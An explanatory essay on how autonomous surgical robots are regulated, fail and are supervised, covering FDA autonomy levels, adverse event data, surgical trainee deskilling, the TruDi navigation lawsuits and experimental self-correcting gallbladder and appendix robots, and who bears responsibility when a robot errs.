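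Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, identified 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and December 2023, including new versions of older machines. They rated 42 at Level 1 for autonomy, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. The Level 3 robots prepare bone for knee and hip implants, take samples from the prostate and harvest hair follicles for transplants. Only 19 of the 49, including all three at Level 3, came with data from clinical testing. The FDA cleared most of the robots because their makers showed they were substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

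Reviewers put the same machines at different levels. Yang and colleagues count remote-controlled robots as Level 0, but Lee and colleagues start their scale at Level 1 and put the da Vinci there. *Surgery 4.0*, a recent review, puts robots that mill bone at Level 4, along with lasers that reshape the eye. A hospital considering buying a robot would learn more by asking which of the four functions it performs than by asking its level.

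The most autonomous surgical robots in use mostly work on parts of the body that a surgeon can hold still. Once the surgeon has fixed a bone in position, the robot can follow a plan made from a scan. Soft tissue stretches, slides and bleeds, so a plan may be out of date before the robot finishes. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) lists some soft-tissue tasks that researchers have automated, such as stitching and clipping vessels, but notes that autonomous robotic surgery "remains largely confined to academic research".

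### When the robot fails during an operation

Even a robot with no autonomy can break down with its instruments inside a patient. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013. The reports covered 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In 1,557 cases, broken or burnt pieces of an instrument fell into the patient. In 1,078 cases, instruments did something the surgeon hadn't intended, such as moving without a command, and two of these patients died.

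From 2007 onwards, there were about 83 reported injuries and deaths for every 100,000 robotic procedures, or one in 1,200. The rate stayed fairly constant as robotic surgery spread. This rate doesn't show whether robots made surgery safer or more dangerous, because patients also die in operations without robots and the analysis didn't include those operations for comparison. About a third of the reported deaths resulted from risks or complications of the surgery itself. Most of the death reports contained little or no information about the cause.

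About 98 per cent of the reports came from manufacturers and distributors, and the rest came from volunteers such as doctors and patients. Manufacturers must report serious injuries and deaths, but they can't report incidents that hospitals don't tell them about, so Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their figures as minimums. The number of reports rose sharply after the middle of 2012, but the manufacturer had changed its reporting practices that year, and press coverage in 2013 probably prompted more reports.

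The reports are more useful for showing what surgical teams had to cope with. In 536 cases the robot showed a system error, and in 330 of these the team converted, meaning they continued without the robot. A team can convert to laparoscopy, using hand-held instruments through small cuts, or to open surgery through a large cut.

A surgeon rarely gets to practise this. Reports that name a specialty record 552 conversions among about 1.74 million American robotic operations from 2007 to 2013, or one in about 3,100. At that rate, a surgeon who does 200 robotic operations a year would convert about once in 16 years. The true rate must be higher, because hospitals don't report every failure and surgeons also convert when a patient bleeds heavily even though the robot is working. But conversion may still be too rare to keep surgeons in practice, and a bleeding patient leaves no time to relearn open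 surgery. Bainbridge's final irony applies here, because the more reliable the robot is, the more deliberately a hospital has to train its surgeons to work without it.

Yang and colleagues predicted that dexterity and basic surgical skills might decline as robots took over more of the work, but they did not measure a decline. Robots would not be the only cause, because laparoscopy had already replaced many open operations. The youngest surgeons are probably most at risk, since many of their teachers mastered open surgery first.

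### Trainees who watch

Matt Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new technology, spent two years investigating how trainee surgeons learn to use robots. He observed 94 operations at five hospitals, 478 hours in total, then interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 other leading teaching hospitals (*Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills*, 2022).

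Open surgery usually needs four hands, so the surgeon has to let a trainee help, and the trainee learns by doing gradually more. A robot lets an expert operate alone. In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), Beane says trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice" in robotic surgery. At that rate, a trainee who would have spent two hours working on the patient in an open operation would get only six to twelve minutes at the console. Even then, the senior surgeon often corrects her in front of everyone or takes back control.

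A minority of trainees became competent anyway, through what Beane calls "shadow learning". *Shadow Learning* (2018), his academic paper on the research, describes how they specialised early in robotic surgery and got less general training as a result, rehearsed extensively away from patients, and operated near the limit of their ability with little expert supervision. Rules and professional norms required more supervision than this, but nobody punished the trainees. In an article for KevinMD (2018), Beane explains that senior surgeons then gave more console time to the trainees who were already good, which left less for the others. He adds that most of those who succeeded were heading for jobs that needed general skills.

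Shadow learning also puts patients at risk when a trainee struggles without enough supervision, and the patient may not know it is happening. A patient whose surgeon does everything herself is operated on by the more skilled person, but trainees then get less practice, which harms people who will need a surgeon in 20 years.

Beane's fieldwork shows how trainees lose practice, but it did not measure how their later patients fared. Hospitals have also changed since then. Under a 2025 curriculum at the University of California, San Francisco, general surgery trainees are expected to practise on a simulator whenever possible. But the senior surgeon still decides how much time they get at the console, and has the same reasons as before to keep operating.

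These trainees failed to acquire a skill because the robot made their help unnecessary, even though it made no decisions. Keeping a person in control of every movement is therefore not enough to prevent deskilling. Hospitals could reserve certain steps of routine operations for trainees.

### When the navigation may be wrong

In 2021 the medical device company Acclarent added AI to TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that had been on the market for about three years. The software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points the surgeon chooses. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, the FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injury before the change and at least 100 after it. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. According to the reports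 to the FDA, most of these injuries happened because the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

After the change, the FDA received about nine times as many reports per year as before, but this is weak evidence against the AI. Surgeons may have used the system much more often, and the FDA sometimes gets several reports about one incident. Nobody has confirmed these reports, and they are not meant to establish causes. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, told Reuters that there is no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury.

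Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations in Texas have sued, claiming that the AI contributed. In one case, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", which supplies blood to the brain. Acclarent denies the allegations, and Reuters could not verify them.

If the lawyer's account is right, being in charge of the operation did not help the surgeon, because he had no sign that he should stop. A surgeon can check the program by placing her instrument on a piece of bone she recognises and seeing whether the screen shows it there. This only works if she knows the anatomy well enough to recognise the bone without the screen. Even then, the program might be accurate at the bone and wrong a centimetre away.

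Regulators don't catch every fault before a device goes on sale. Reuters reports that makers of most AI-enabled devices don't have to test them on patients first. Researchers from three American universities linked 60 such devices to 182 recalls, 43 per cent of them within a year of FDA authorisation. This was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Surgeons have already been relying on a device by the time it is recalled, though an early recall can mean that the maker found the fault quickly.

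### A robot that corrects its own mistakes

The navigation system leaves the cutting to the surgeon. But in *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), a team led from Johns Hopkins University, describe a robot they trained to do part of a gallbladder removal on its own. One part of its software produces a written instruction for the next task, such as grabbing a tube or correcting a mistake, and another part turns the instruction into movements. According to the news site ZME Science, the robot learned from more than 16,000 demonstrations on pig gallbladders, which included recoveries from mistakes.

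The researchers tested the robot on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, and it succeeded every time without human help. It corrected itself about six times per procedure on average. According to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*, the robot was slower than an experienced surgeon but achieved comparable results.

*ImitateCholec*, a paper describing a dataset for training such robots, shows that the robot's 17 tasks make up only the phase in which a surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery. Some headlines wrongly announced that the robot had performed a full operation. Eight successes are also too few to show that it is reliable, because a robot that failed in three procedures out of ten would still have about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

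The experiment shows even less about live patients. Dead tissue doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing, so a robot that misses its grip can try again, whereas in a live patient the same slip might tear the artery. Axel Krieger, who led the work, told Medical Design Briefs that the next step was to test the robot on live animals. If those tests succeeded, he said, the team could seek approval for a first study in people.

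Self-correction also makes the supervisor's job harder. A surgeon watching this robot would see it make about six mistakes per procedure and correct nearly all of them, so she would soon learn to wait. If the robot then made a mistake it couldn't correct, she would have to recognise this before the mistake did any damage. A robot that stopped for her help after every mistake would be slower, but it would keep her involved.

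By September 2026 another team, Yee and colleagues, had tried a robot on live animals. They recorded surgeons' movements with sensors attached to ordinary instruments, and used 849 recordings from four rabbits to train the robot to remove an appendix. It completed the operation in three of four other rabbits. The surgeon told the robot when to move on to the next phase, because the program meant to recognise the phases had failed with the camera used in these operations. The robot could switch on its electric cutting tool only if several conditions were met, one of which a human operator controlled. The researchers do not claim that the robot was fully autonomous.

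They also found that training the robot on dead rabbits first did not change any of its decisions in live rabbits. Other robots may learn differently, but this is another reason not to expect success on a gallbladder from a butcher to carry over to a patient.

Despite these limits, there is still a case for delegation. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* describes early experiments in which supervised robots matched or surpassed the precision and consistency of experts at joining soft tissue. If a robot's stitches leak less often than a surgeon's, patients have a strong reason to prefer the robot. Susienka's dignity argument gives them little reason to refuse it, since a patient under anaesthetic gains no recognition from having a person hold the needle. The argument applies more to the decision whether to operate.

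### What the surgeon answers for

Under the current approach to clearing robots at Levels 2 and 3, the surgeon reviews the robot's plans or actions, decides which it should carry out and bears the responsibility. Lee and colleagues think this may be adequate now, but not for robots with more autonomy. Even now, whether this approach is fair depends on what the surgeon can understand.

Before a surgeon approves a robot's plan for milling a knee, she needs to know which scan the plan is based on and what kinds of patient the software handles badly. She should also have planned enough knees herself to notice a bad angle. To override the robot, she must recognise a wrong cut in time to stop it and be able to finish by hand. If she can do all this and still approves a plan that is visibly wrong, she should answer for the result. If the software misread the scan in a way she could not have detected,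 blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone.

Other people, possibly many, then have to answer for it. In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) argue that AI that supports clinical decisions spreads causal, moral and legal responsibility over developers, hospitals and doctors. They give the example of German hospitals, where the head physician is responsible for the department and the management for the equipment, while the patient may also sue the doctor who treated her. They think responsibility gaps result when institutions manage this diffusion badly, and so are not inevitable.

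The lawsuits over TruDi show how hard it can be to establish who is responsible for a failure. Acclarent says that it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. A court order keeps the surgeon's records from the public. A hospital could avoid part of this problem by agreeing with the supplier before the first operation who will investigate a failure, who will keep the data and who will compensate the patient.

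Even the regulator's role becomes unclear with more autonomous robots. The FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine, and Yang and colleagues point out that a Level 5 robot, and possibly a Level 4 one, would be both a device and a practitioner. They suggest that the FDA could certify the robot's design and the medical profession could license the robot as it does surgeons. Hospitals might take a licence as assurance that the robot is competent, but a person would still have to explain to an injured patient what went wrong.

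Patients should be told before the operation which steps a machine will perform or guide, and whether it has been tested on people, since the term "robotic surgery" doesn't make either clear. They should also know about money that might influence the surgeon's choice of device. The surgeon who performed both Texas operations had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent by 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi.

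A long list of technical details would probably confuse patients more than help them. The most useful question a patient can ask may be what the surgeon will do if the robot fails. If the surgeon has not done the operation without the robot in ten years, the patient can ask for a colleague who still operates without it to be available.
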